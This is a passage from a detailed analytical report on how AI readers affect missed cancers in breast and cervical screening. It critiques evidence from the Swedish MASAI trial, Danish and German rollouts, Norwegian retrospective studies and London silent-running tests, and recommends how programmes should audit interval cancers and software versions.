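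Newer smear-reading software also learns from data, and MAVARIC's 8% loss probably does not apply to it. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial at four centres in China in which assistance raised sensitivity from 71.3% to 85.7%. The four readers were not experts, so they had more room to improve than the readers in Manchester.

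The problem of checking the filed slides remains. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million Chinese women, reports that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the slides that AI called normal, and suggests that most women with such results could skip manual reading. Like the 96% agreement in the Northern Ireland look-back, this figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most slides are normal. If cytologists call 15 slides in 1,000 abnormal, software that passed every slide would have 98.5% of its normal results confirmed.

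The Norwegian proposal for mammograms would save about 70% of reading and miss 2.7% of detected cancers, which is much better than FocalPoint's 22% and 3.1%, as far as two different diseases can be compared. But like FocalPoint's, its miss rate leaves out disease that the human readers also missed. Once a programme stops reading the low-scoring images, it no longer has even the human readings that MAVARIC used to find the first ten.

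## Missed cancers where AI already reads mammograms: Sweden, Denmark and Germany

Sweden tested a current AI reader early on, unlike the American clinics that adopted CAD. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly allocated about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with or without AI, then followed them for two years to see who developed cancer after a normal result. At about the same time, the Capital Region of Denmark and 12 screening sites in Germany were using AI in routine screening without randomising anyone. Radiologists in all three countries found more cancers with AI. The Swedish trial offers by far the best evidence on whether they also missed fewer.

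### How the Swedish trial worked

The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place at four sites in south-west Sweden, where the screening programme invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the 2023 safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that after a radiographer had taken the X-rays, the image archive randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out, so the two groups should have differed only by chance and by how radiologists read their images.

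In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, if it was 8 or more, the software's marks after a first look without them. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

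| AI score | Readers | Women (first 39,996 in the AI group) | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One radiologist, with marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with marks | 2,875 | 208 |
| No score (software failed) | Two radiologists, without AI | 306 | 0 |

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that an image scored 10 should look harder at it, and one who knows that it scored 3 should be slower to recall the woman over a doubtful shadow. The table suggests that this was a reasonable choice. But when a cancer got a low score, one radiologist read the images instead of two, and that radiologist had good reason to expect no cancer.

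As an early safety check, the researchers could also have stopped the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had been as low as 3 per 1,000, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1. The check would have caught only a large drop in detection, of about two in five of the usual cancers.

### Eleven fewer interval cancers

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main result for 105,915 women. They counted cancers diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screen, or within two years of the last screen. Their rates are not comparable with England's, because England's cover three years and leave out non-invasive disease.

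| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Radiologists' readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The MASAI trial's main aim was to show non-inferiority. When a conventional trial finds no clear difference between two methods, it may have been too small to detect one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, then have to show that the true difference is very unlikely to exceed that margin. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the extra cancers against reading work.

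The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly passed the trial's main test, for non-inferiority, which required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20. By the usual formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper end to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. Two cancers should not change anyone's view of the software much, so the whole range is more informative than the label "non-inferior".

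The 20% margin was also fairly generous, equal to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women on a rate of 1.76. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, which would be 0.35 to 0.53 per 1,000 at the trial's rate. If all the extra interval cancers were of this kind, AI-supported reading could have increased these visible misses by two-thirds, or even doubled them, and stayed within the margin.

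The actual result was better than that, but its confidence interval is wide. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI (confidence interval 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more). For comparison, England's entire official false-negative rate is about 0.2 per 1,000.

The gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The two groups had 175 interval cancers between them. If AI made no difference, each cancer was about equally likely to occur in either group, so the split should resemble 175 coin tosses, where the gap between heads and tails averages between 10 and 11. A gap at least as large as the trial's would occur by chance about four times in ten, which is what the published p-value of 0.41 means.

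The breakdown by type of cancer is also inconclusive. The AI group had 43 invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive types and the other group had 59, which is encouraging, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the study "was not powered to show superiority". To have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

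AI-supported reading probably leads to no more interval cancers than double reading, and perhaps slightly fewer, with 44% less reading. Lund University, which ran the trial, put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That goes further than the data allow, and many interval cancers are new tumours that no reader missed. For someone who had no view beforehand, the odds that AI-supported reading is at least as good as double reading are about four to one. This is a strong case for using it, but the remaining one-in-five chance that it is worse is too large to assume that nothing has gone wrong.

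The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031), but about 70% of it comes from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. When the Dutch programme switched to digital mammography, sensitivity also rose because screening found more cancers.

### Nearly five years for one version

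MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Follow-up ended in December 2024, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), and the interval cancer results came out at the end of January 2026, almost five years after the first screen. The detection rate was available much sooner. Lång and colleagues extracted their data on 12 September 2022, checked patient records because the cancer registry was running late, and had a preliminary count about a week later.

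All of this evidence comes from version 1.7.0, used with one make of X-ray machine by 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, at a single reading unit. Denmark's Capital Region also started with version 1.7.0, but by early 2026 it was using version 2.1.0-B. So when the best evidence on interval cancers appeared, at least one large programme had already replaced the version studied.

The Swedish team stored the trial's mammograms so that they can run newer versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This should show which cancers a new version would flag, but not how radiologists would respond to the flags. Radiologists' behaviour may also change as they get used to the software. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could encourage people to rely on AI too much.

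The trial also does not yet show how many of the 82 interval cancers were misses. Lång told AuntMinnieEurope that her team was still reviewing which of them were visible in retrospect (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

### Denmark before and after AI

The Capital Region, around Copenhagen, invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. It began using Transpara on 18 November 2021, mainly to save radiologists' time. One senior radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara gave low scores, and two read the rest with the software's help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared about the last 13 months before AI with the first 11 months of using it.

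| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Detection rate per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Non-invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Median time since last screen | 845 days | 993 days |

With AI, radiologists found more cancers, recalled fewer women and did a third less reading, which appears better than the programme had hoped for. But the programme was running late, and the women in the AI group had gone about five months longer without a screen than those in the comparison group. The longer gap gave more tumours time to grow large enough to see, so the same radiologists would have found more cancers even without AI.

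At 2 to 3 new cancers per 1,000 women a year, the range Offman and Duffy give, a 148-day delay would add roughly 0.8 to 1.2 cancers per 1,000, compared with a total rise in detection of about 1.3 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms before the delayed screen, so the delay probably explains only part of the rise.

In a 2026 talk to doctors, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Ilse Vejborg, who heads the region's programme, broke down detection rates by the time since a woman's last mammogram. Among women screened after a gap of 2.33 to 2.66 years, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 before AI and 9.6 with it. The breakdown cannreally separate the effect of AI from that of a longer gap, because most of the AI group was in the longest band and hardly anyone in the earlier group was. Within the AI group, detection fell from 10.3 per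 1,000 in the shortest band to 7.7 in the longest, although a longer gap should raise it. The few women in the AI group with shorter gaps may have been at higher risk. The programme had given priority to women with a previous breast cancer, for example.

The fall in recalls, from 3.09% of women just before AI to 2.46% afterwards, is also less impressive because the earlier rate was unusually high. The region had recalled 2.5% in the round before the study, so the later rate was a return to normal. The AI period mixes two settings, because on 3 May 2022 the programme raised the highest score that needed only one reader from 5 to 7.

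Vejborg's talk also covered cancers that the software missed. Between November 2021 and December 2022, the software put 53,438 examinations in the low-score group. Radiologists read them and recalled 215 women, 14 of whom had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the current images with the old ones, but the software used only the current images. If radiologists had not read the low-scoring mammograms, as some have proposed, those 14 women would have received a normal result.

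### The missing Danish interval cancers

Lauritzen and colleagues followed every woman for at least 180 days. That is long enough to confirm cancer in women who had been recalled, but most interval cancers appear later. Two American radiologists, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, consider this follow-up too short to assess false negatives, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

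RKKP, the body that runs Denmark's clinical quality databases, publishes interval cancer figures for each region. In its *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), the main measure for the first year is interval cancers as a share of interval and screen-detected cancers combined. In the Capital Region this was 13.3% for the round that ended in September 2020 and 11.6% for the next, which ran until April 2023. These figures alone don't show whether AI caused the improvement.

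However, the software arrived partway through the later round. RKKP also left out 51,075 women, 30% of those who had attended, because not enough time had passed since their screen. They were presumably the last women screened, so radiologists would have read their mammograms with AI. If so, around half of the remaining 120,459 women must have been screened before AI arrived.

The measure also has the same weakness as sensitivity in the Swedish trial, because it improves whenever screening finds more cancers. Dividing by the number of women instead gives a different picture:

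| Capital Region | Round to September 2020 | Round to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a year's follow-up | 159,753 | 120,459 |
| Interval cancers in the first year | 161 | 126 |
| As a share of cancers found | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| Per 1,000 women screened | 1.01 | 1.05 |

The rate per woman did not fall, so the whole improvement in the published measure came from cancers found at screening. This does not show that AI failed to help, since half the women's mammograms were read without AI and a difference of 0.04 per 1,000 is well within chance. RKKP's second-year figures would be more informative, but in this report they cover the earlier round, before AI.

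In early 2026, Vejborg's closing slide still listed interval cancer data as the next step. The last women in the published comparison were screened in October 2022 and reached the two-year mark in October 2024. Denmark has good registries, so a proper comparison should now be possible. It would have to separate women by screening date, and ideally by the two threshold settings. The difference in waiting times would matter less in this comparison, as long as analysts stopped counting cancers at 24 months for everyone.

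### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use AI

The German study, PRAIM, is much larger. It covered 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, and 119 radiologists took part. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues tested software from the Berlin company Vara, which funded the study and helped interpret the data (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025).

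The software labelled about 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists first read the suspicious ones without help. If a radiologist was about to mark one of them as normal, an alert called the safety net highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

The study did not randomise the women. For each examination, each radiologist could choose between Vara's viewer and the site's usual one, and the examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two readers chose Vara's. This choice nearly made the comparison unusable. Some radiologists cleared the "normal" examinations quickly in Vara's viewer and then went back to the usual one for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. The group without AI therefore ended up with a disproportionate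 share of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a difference of only five percentage points in how often radiologists used Vara's viewer could distort the detection rates by 13.6%.

The researchers dropped their original analysis and reweighted the data to compare similar examinations read by similar pairs of radiologists. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. The adjustment was careful and correctly found almost no effect when tested on a dummy intervention, but it is still weaker evidence than randomisation.

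The safety net seems to have been worthwhile. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer, although the other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The "normal" label is more worrying, because radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the AI group, compared with 25 among the 107,164 in the control group, where neither reader used Vara's viewer. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label.

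One explanation is that the label led radiologists to look less carefully and overlook perhaps 16 cancers. The numbers are small, however, and the gap is only just larger than chance would produce. Radiologists may also have switched to their usual viewer when an image labelled "normal" looked odd. Even if the effect is real, the cancers that the safety net caught would outweigh 16 extra misses. But those 16 women would have no reason to suspect a missed cancer, and only interval cancers could confirm the misses.

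### What delays the German count

Eisemann and colleagues did not count interval cancers in their 2025 paper. They followed women for at least 200 days and left interval cancers to a later analysis, after two to three years. The last women in the study reached two years in February 2025, after the paper had come out, and registries then need time to complete their records.

Another, more avoidable obstacle to linkage is that the researchers combined the programme's records with the AI data and stored them anonymously in the study database. This protects the women's privacy, but nobody can match an anonymous record to a cancer registry. Someone would have to find the later cancers in the records that still identify the women, then attach them to the right AI results. A programme that expects to study interval cancers should keep a protected key from the start, so that a trusted body can do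 the matching later.

Germany's published figures on missed cancers tend to be old. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, written after the first MASAI results, still relied on data from 2011 to 2016 for the share of cancers the German programme detects, about 70%.

When the linked data arrive, the most useful group to study may be the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected. If many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were followed by cancer in the highlighted spot, the radiologists were wrong to reject them. Interval cancers among women the software labelled normal would suggest that the software made errors or led the radiologists to miss cancers. The analysts will need to know which software version read each image, because Vara updated the product ten times during the study and changed the underlying AI models three times.

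### What the extra cancers were

A higher detection rate is still reassuring. If an AI reader were missing large numbers of cancers that radiologists used to find, the number detected would normally fall, and a programme would notice within months. In Sweden, 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and radiologists still found 76 more cancers than in the control group.

The rise in detected cancers does not prove that fewer women had a cancer missed, partly because many of the extra cancers were non-invasive. The Swedish figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

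| | Extra cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Share of the extra that were non-invasive | Rise in invasive cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (randomised) | 1.4 | 30% | 24% |
| Denmark (before and after) | 1.3 | 49% | 11%, could be chance |
| Germany (radiologists' choice) | 1.0 | About 60% | 8%, could be chance |

Non-invasive cancers seldom become interval cancers. RKKP's steering group cites an estimate that 30–50% of DCIS would become invasive without adequate surgery. The rest is overdiagnosis, meaning that screening finds a cancer that would never have troubled the woman, and she is treated unnecessarily. An AI reader that was particularly good at spotting calcifications could raise the detection rate by finding more DCIS without preventing any interval cancers. CAD seems to have done something similar.

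The Swedish data are more encouraging than this worst case. About half of the extra non-invasive cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to progress, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interpreted the mix of extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. It also correctly described the reduction in interval cancers as non-significant.

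Even so, the Swedish radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same amount of disease, so most of the 65 extra cancers were probably ones that the next screen would have found or that would never have caused symptoms. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the control group should catch up in the next screening round. If the difference persists, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. Lång's team plans to study that round, though the comparison will be harder if the sites have since adopted AI for everyone.

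The detection rate also doesn't show whether a programme is finding more of one kind of cancer and less of another. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, a human paired with AI missed 40 cancers that two humans had found, but found many more that the two humans had missed. If the missed cancers grow faster than the newly found ones, interval cancers could rise along with the detection rate. For example, if an AI reader finds 1.2 more slow-growing cancers per 1,000 women and 0.2 fewer fast-growing ones, the detection rate rises by 1 per 1,000 and the programme reports a success. Within two years, the interval cancer rate has risen by up to 0.2 per 1,000, as much as if England's false negatives had doubled.

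The German results show a faint sign of this pattern. After adjustment, radiologists found 0.6 high-grade invasive cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without, a fall of 29% that was only just statistically significant. High-grade tumours tend to grow fast. The difference may well be spurious, since the study made many such comparisons and grade was missing more often in the AI group. The Swedish results also suggest the opposite, since screening with AI found 21 more invasive cancers of the more aggressive types. The German programme could settle the matter by checking whether women in the AI group had more high-grade interval cancers, but not from detection rates, however many women it screens.

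## Running AI again on the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed

A screening programme can match its records to a cancer registry to find women who developed cancer after a normal result. It can then run an AI reader on each woman's earlier mammogram, note the score, and check whether any mark falls where doctors later found the tumour. Lång and colleagues did this for 429 Swedish women in 2021, and research groups in Norway, Switzerland and the United States have since tried it with other products or newer versions. This is fairly quick because the images and diagnoses already exist.

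### A million Norwegian mammograms

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's software on 1,017,208 examinations that ten Norwegian breast centres carried out between 2004 and 2021. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 to screening every two years, and two radiologists had read each examination without AI. The radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 were diagnosed as interval cancers within two years. Vara calculates one score to identify normal examinations and another to identify suspicious ones.

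| Examinations | Share of the cancers found at screening | Share of the interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 50% | 0.4% (21) | 18.9% (342) |
| Lowest-scoring 70% | 1.8% (107) | 34.5% (625) |
| Lowest-scoring 90% | 7.1% (423) | 61.6% (1,116) |
| Highest-scoring 3% | 81.5% (4,871) | 19.0% (344) |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 63.5% (3,795) | 8.1% (147) |

Leaving the lowest-scoring 70% of images unread would have made no difference to the women whose 625 interval cancers make up the 34.5%, because radiologists did read their images and the cancers still came to light between screens. The programme would instead have missed the 107 cancers that radiologists found at screening despite a low score. That is one in about 6,700 unread examinations, and it would have lowered the programme's sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. In 12 of the 107 cases, both radiologists had independently recorded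 at least intermediate suspicion, so the software should probably have scored them higher.

A programme could recover some of this loss by acting on the highest scores. The top 1% contained 147 interval cancers. Radiologists had discussed 51 of these at a consensus meeting, and had recalled and cleared 21 of the women. Neither radiologist had flagged the other 96 for discussion. If the programme had discussed those too and found every cancer, it would nearly have made up for the 107. This is the most favourable case, because Hovda and colleagues had no record of where the software put its marks, and radiologists may still miss a tumour if the mark is in the wrong place.

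The scores can't show whether any of the 625 low-scoring interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammograms. These cancers were more aggressive than the high-scoring ones, with 39% of the highest grade compared with 25% of those in the top 3% of scores. Many were therefore probably fast-growing tumours that were tiny or absent at the time of the screen. But software that was bad at recognising aggressive cancers would produce the same pattern.

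If a programme stopped reading the low-scoring images, the missed cancers would be slow to show up in its interval cancer figures. For every 100,000 examinations, Norway had about 61 interval cancers in the low-scoring group. Leaving those images unread would add at most 11 more, but chance alone can move a count of 61 by about 15 in either direction.

### What reviewers could see

Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, looked back at the screening images for 46 interval cancers to find out whether the cancers had been visible. The women had three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis) in Bergen in 2018 and 2019. The cancers appear to come from the same 30,724 examinations used in the earlier proposal to leave 70% of images unread.

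Three radiologists, who could not see the AI results, agreed on a category for each cancer. Their scale is similar to the NHS scale but divides the subtle cases more finely. The software, Transpara 2.1, marks only examinations that score at least 8 out of 10.

| Radiologists' verdict on the old image | AI score 1–7, no marks | Highest-scoring mark on the cancer | Highest-scoring mark elsewhere | Total |
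|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sign (false negative) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Subtle sign that might not justify a recall | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Non-specific sign, no reason to recall | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Nothing to see | 12 | 1 | 6 | 19 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 11 | 46 |

Moshina and colleagues treat the top two rows as cancers that screening might have found. The software correctly marked 10 of those 18, or 22% of all 46. The low-scoring column gives a rough idea of what the 625 cancers in the larger Norwegian study might include. One of the 19 low-scoring images had an obvious sign. At that rate, about 33 of the 625 women would have had an obvious cancer that the software scored low and two radiologists passed as normal. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 160, even ignoring the differences in software and type of mammogram.

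Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, carried out a similar review in eastern Switzerland with another product, ProFound AI. They mixed in 90 mammograms from women without cancer, a precaution missing from the Irish slide review. The radiologists thought 37 of the 119 women with interval cancers should have had further tests. Fifteen of those 37 had already had further tests after the original screen, but staff had wrongly cleared them.

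The software scored 51% of the 37 and 13% of the 82 at least 50 out of 100. Subelack and colleagues conclude that it can pick out some cancers that radiologists cannot see. But they also report that 13% of women without cancer score that high, so the software seems to have done no better than chance on the 82. They did not have the tumours' positions, which might have shown whether any of the high scores were more than luck.

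In all these studies, radiologists had read the original mammograms without AI. At Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, by contrast, one radiologist reads each mammogram with Transpara's results on the screen. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about women there with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, the small markers that doctors leave after taking a sample. But it also reports interval cancers among all 24,427 women in the study. There were only 18, and 10 of those women had had neither surgery nor clips.

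The software gave 8 of the 18 mammograms a low score, marked the wrong place on 7 and the cancer on 3. Those three had intermediate scores, as did about a third of women without cancer, so the radiologists had little reason to recall those three women. Half of the 18 cancers were found on MRI scans of high-risk women and may not have been visible on mammograms.

Three in 18 is 17%, whereas RSNA reported that the software located nearly a third of interval cancers in a 2025 American study in which researchers ran AI afterwards. Ambinder and colleagues think studies of that kind may overstate the benefit, because they assume that a radiologist would have acted on every mark. That seems right, but the gap has another cause. When AI is in live use, a cancer that it marks and a radiologist then finds never becomes an interval cancer. Suppose the software would mark 30 of 100 interval cancers.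 If radiologists act on 20 of the marks, 80 interval cancers remain and 10 of them (12.5%) have a mark. If radiologists ignore every mark, the share stays at 30%. In a programme that uses AI, a rising share of interval cancers with correct marks is therefore not a good sign, since it may mean that radiologists are dismissing more of the marks.

### Attributing a miss

For each interval cancer, reviewers need the old image, the position of the tumour, the AI output from the day of screening and the decisions staff made. They should decide whether the cancer was visible before they see the AI output. They can then put the case into one of four categories. The last two columns show how the 46 Norwegian cancers fall into these categories, and the results depend heavily on whether subtle signs count as visible.

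| Category | What the records show | Where to look for the cause | Cases if subtle signs count | Cases if only obvious signs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was visible | Reviewers see no sign that warranted a recall | Usually nowhere | 28 | 38 |
| AI scored low and readers saw nothing | Visible sign, score below the threshold | Software version, threshold, readers | 4 | 1 |
| AI flagged the wrong place | Visible sign, mark elsewhere | Software, and whatever attracted the mark | 4 | 2 |
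| AI flagged the right place and was overruled | Visible sign with a mark on it, but no diagnosis | Reader, consensus meeting or assessment clinic | 10 | 5 |

The software was not in use in Bergen at the time, so the last row counts cancers that radiologists would have had a chance to act on if it had been. But radiologists do overrule correct marks, as they did with 13 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. In one of those cases, the software had marked the cancer in one breast and a harmless spot in the other, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. Wrong marks can also crowd out correct ones, because Transpara marks at most two findings on each view. In a woman with scars or clips, there may be no mark left for the cancer.

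One of the women in Bergen had a normal result in 2018, when she was 57. In 2019 doctors diagnosed an 18 mm high-grade cancer in her left breast. Suppose the software had been running in 2018 and had given the output the researchers obtained later.

1. The reviewers, blind to the AI results, see a mass in the upper outer part of the breast and call it a false negative. The cancer was visible.
2. The software gave the examination a score of 8. A service that flags scores of 8 and above would have flagged it. In a service that flags only scores of 10, the review would stop here, and the case would go down as one that the AI scored low.
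3. The software's mark was in the same breast but not on the tumour. In the service that flags scores of 8, the AI flagged the wrong place.
4. Both radiologists passed the image, so they missed the cancer too. If they had looked at the mark, they would have found nothing there and might have felt reassured about the rest of the breast.

The software marks only regions that score above 42, and the one region it marked on her mammogram scored 43. An audit that recorded only the overall score would have counted her cancer as found by the software.

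At Johns Hopkins, 188 of 205 cancers were on mammograms that the software gave at least an intermediate score, but it marked the tumour itself in only 175. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares software with 1,258 NHS readers, whose sensitivity also fell, from 87.5% to 83.2%, when they had to point to the tumour and not just the correct breast.

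Services also need a rule for deciding whether the AI marked the cancer in the right place. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reviewed 120 Norwegian interval cancers with the top AI score. The software had marked the tumour in at least one of the two views of the breast in 93 of them, but in both views in only 26. For cancers found at screening, it marked the tumour in both views in 100 of 126. A radiologist is probably less likely to act on a mark in only one view.

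### Keeping the old version and its scores

The example of the woman in Bergen was based on the assumption that the software would have given her mammogram the same output in 2018. That is true only if the version is the same, and Transpara 2.1 did not become available to clinics until December 2024. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations.

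The new version, 2.1, was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found, giving its top score to 689 of 737, compared with 642 for version 1.7. Of 200 interval cancers, version 1.7 gave the top score to 90 and version 2.1 to 89, but only 66 got it from both. Another 24 got it only from version 1.7, and 23 only from version 2.1. An auditor who used version 2.1 to find out what version 1.7 had flagged would be wrong about those 47 cancers. Denmark's Capital Region, which has made much the same switch, could easily run into this problem.

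An update can also change what a given score means, as *Is a score enough?* points out, and radiologists may not know it has happened. In the Norwegian data, the share of all examinations with the top score rose from 10.2% to 10.7%. A service that sends those examinations to two readers would have slightly more reading to do without changing its threshold.

Keeping the old version of the AI may not be enough to reproduce a score, because the score also depends on how the X-ray machine processed the image. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 machines in the UK, describes a range of processing versions, settings and doses, and the software on the machines changed over time. In the Swiss study, ProFound AI could not read images from some of the older machines, so the researchers could score only 119 of the 242 mammograms they had collected.

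Saving the output on the day of the screen, along with the version and threshold, is much safer than rerunning the AI later. The files are small, and nobody has to get old software working on old images. The saved output should include scores for regions that fell below the marking threshold. Transpara showed no marks for the 19 low-scoring cancers in Bergen, so the reviewers could not tell whether it had almost flagged the tumour or given it no weight at all. In an NHS study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 72% of cancers that appeared between screens or at the next one also had no marked region. A working copy of each version is still useful as a backup and for searching the archive for similar misses, so programmes should ask suppliers for one before signing a contract.

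### Why the software cannot judge its own misses

When an AI tool has missed an interval cancer, a low score from running it again is not evidence that the cancer wasn't visible, even though software is not subject to hindsight bias. The same version gives the same image the same score, so the second run only repeats the first. Counting that score as evidence would put all of the AI reader's misses in the category where nobody is at fault. In Bergen, these would have included four cancers that the radiologists could see.

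The newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 23 of the 110 interval cancers that version 1.7 had scored lower. But it would also have wrongly suggested that there was nothing to see on the mammograms for some of the 24 cancers that only version 1.7 had flagged.

Another company's product may miss different cancers, but there is no particular reason to trust it more. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, ran two AI models on mammograms that 281 women had two and four years before screening found their cancer. At least one model put both earlier mammograms in its top 10% for 61 of the women, but both models did so for only 29. For the other 32, the choice of model would determine whether a review concluded that there had been something to find.

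A high score on an old image doesn't prove a miss either. In a companion study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 mammograms that both models had put in their top 5%, from women who had no cancer diagnosis for up to six years afterwards. Most of the marks were on calcifications. Radiologists who could compare with an older mammogram called 93% of the examinations negative, but those without one called only 58% negative. Auditors should therefore also run the software on mammograms from women who stayed well, and give reviewers the older images that the original readers had.

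The software can also influence human reviewers. The radiologists in Koch and colleagues' review could see the AI marks. Among the 27 cancers where the marks were in the wrong place, they saw an obvious or significant sign of the actual cancer in only one. In Bergen, where reviewers could not see the marks, they found such a sign in 4 of 11. The numbers are small, and the two reviews used different versions of the software and different types of mammogram. Still, the difference is what one would expect if people look mainly where the software has placed marks, which would make the software appear to miss fewer visible cancers than it does. Hiding the marks until reviewers have recorded their verdict would prevent this and takes almost no effort.

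## When equipment changes shift an AI reader's threshold: London and Scotland

Suppliers use past images to choose the threshold that determines whether a score leads to a recall. After that, hospitals replace X-ray machines, manufacturers update the machines' software, and different women come for screening. Any of these can cause drift, a change in the AI reader's performance even though the AI itself is the same. Researchers in London and Aberdeen found that, with a fixed threshold, the AI reader flagged far too many women. This is safer than flagging too few, because staff can see the problem within weeks.

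### Silent running at 12 London sites

Kelly and colleagues first tested Google's software on old UK mammograms. It flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and would have recalled 6.5% of all the women, while the first human reader recalled 5.5%. The researchers then ran the software at two London screening services, with 12 sites in total, from late November 2023 to early February 2024. It scored the mammograms of 9,266 women as they arrived, but no reader saw the results, so it did not affect anyone's care.

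Each service had its own threshold, based on its own earlier mammograms. According to the companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to set the threshold and would do the same before any clinical use in the NHS. The age of these images was a problem, because they dated from about 2016. Kelly and colleagues put the gap at eight years.

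| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original threshold** | | |
| Women | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| **After the reset** | | |
| Women | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10% |
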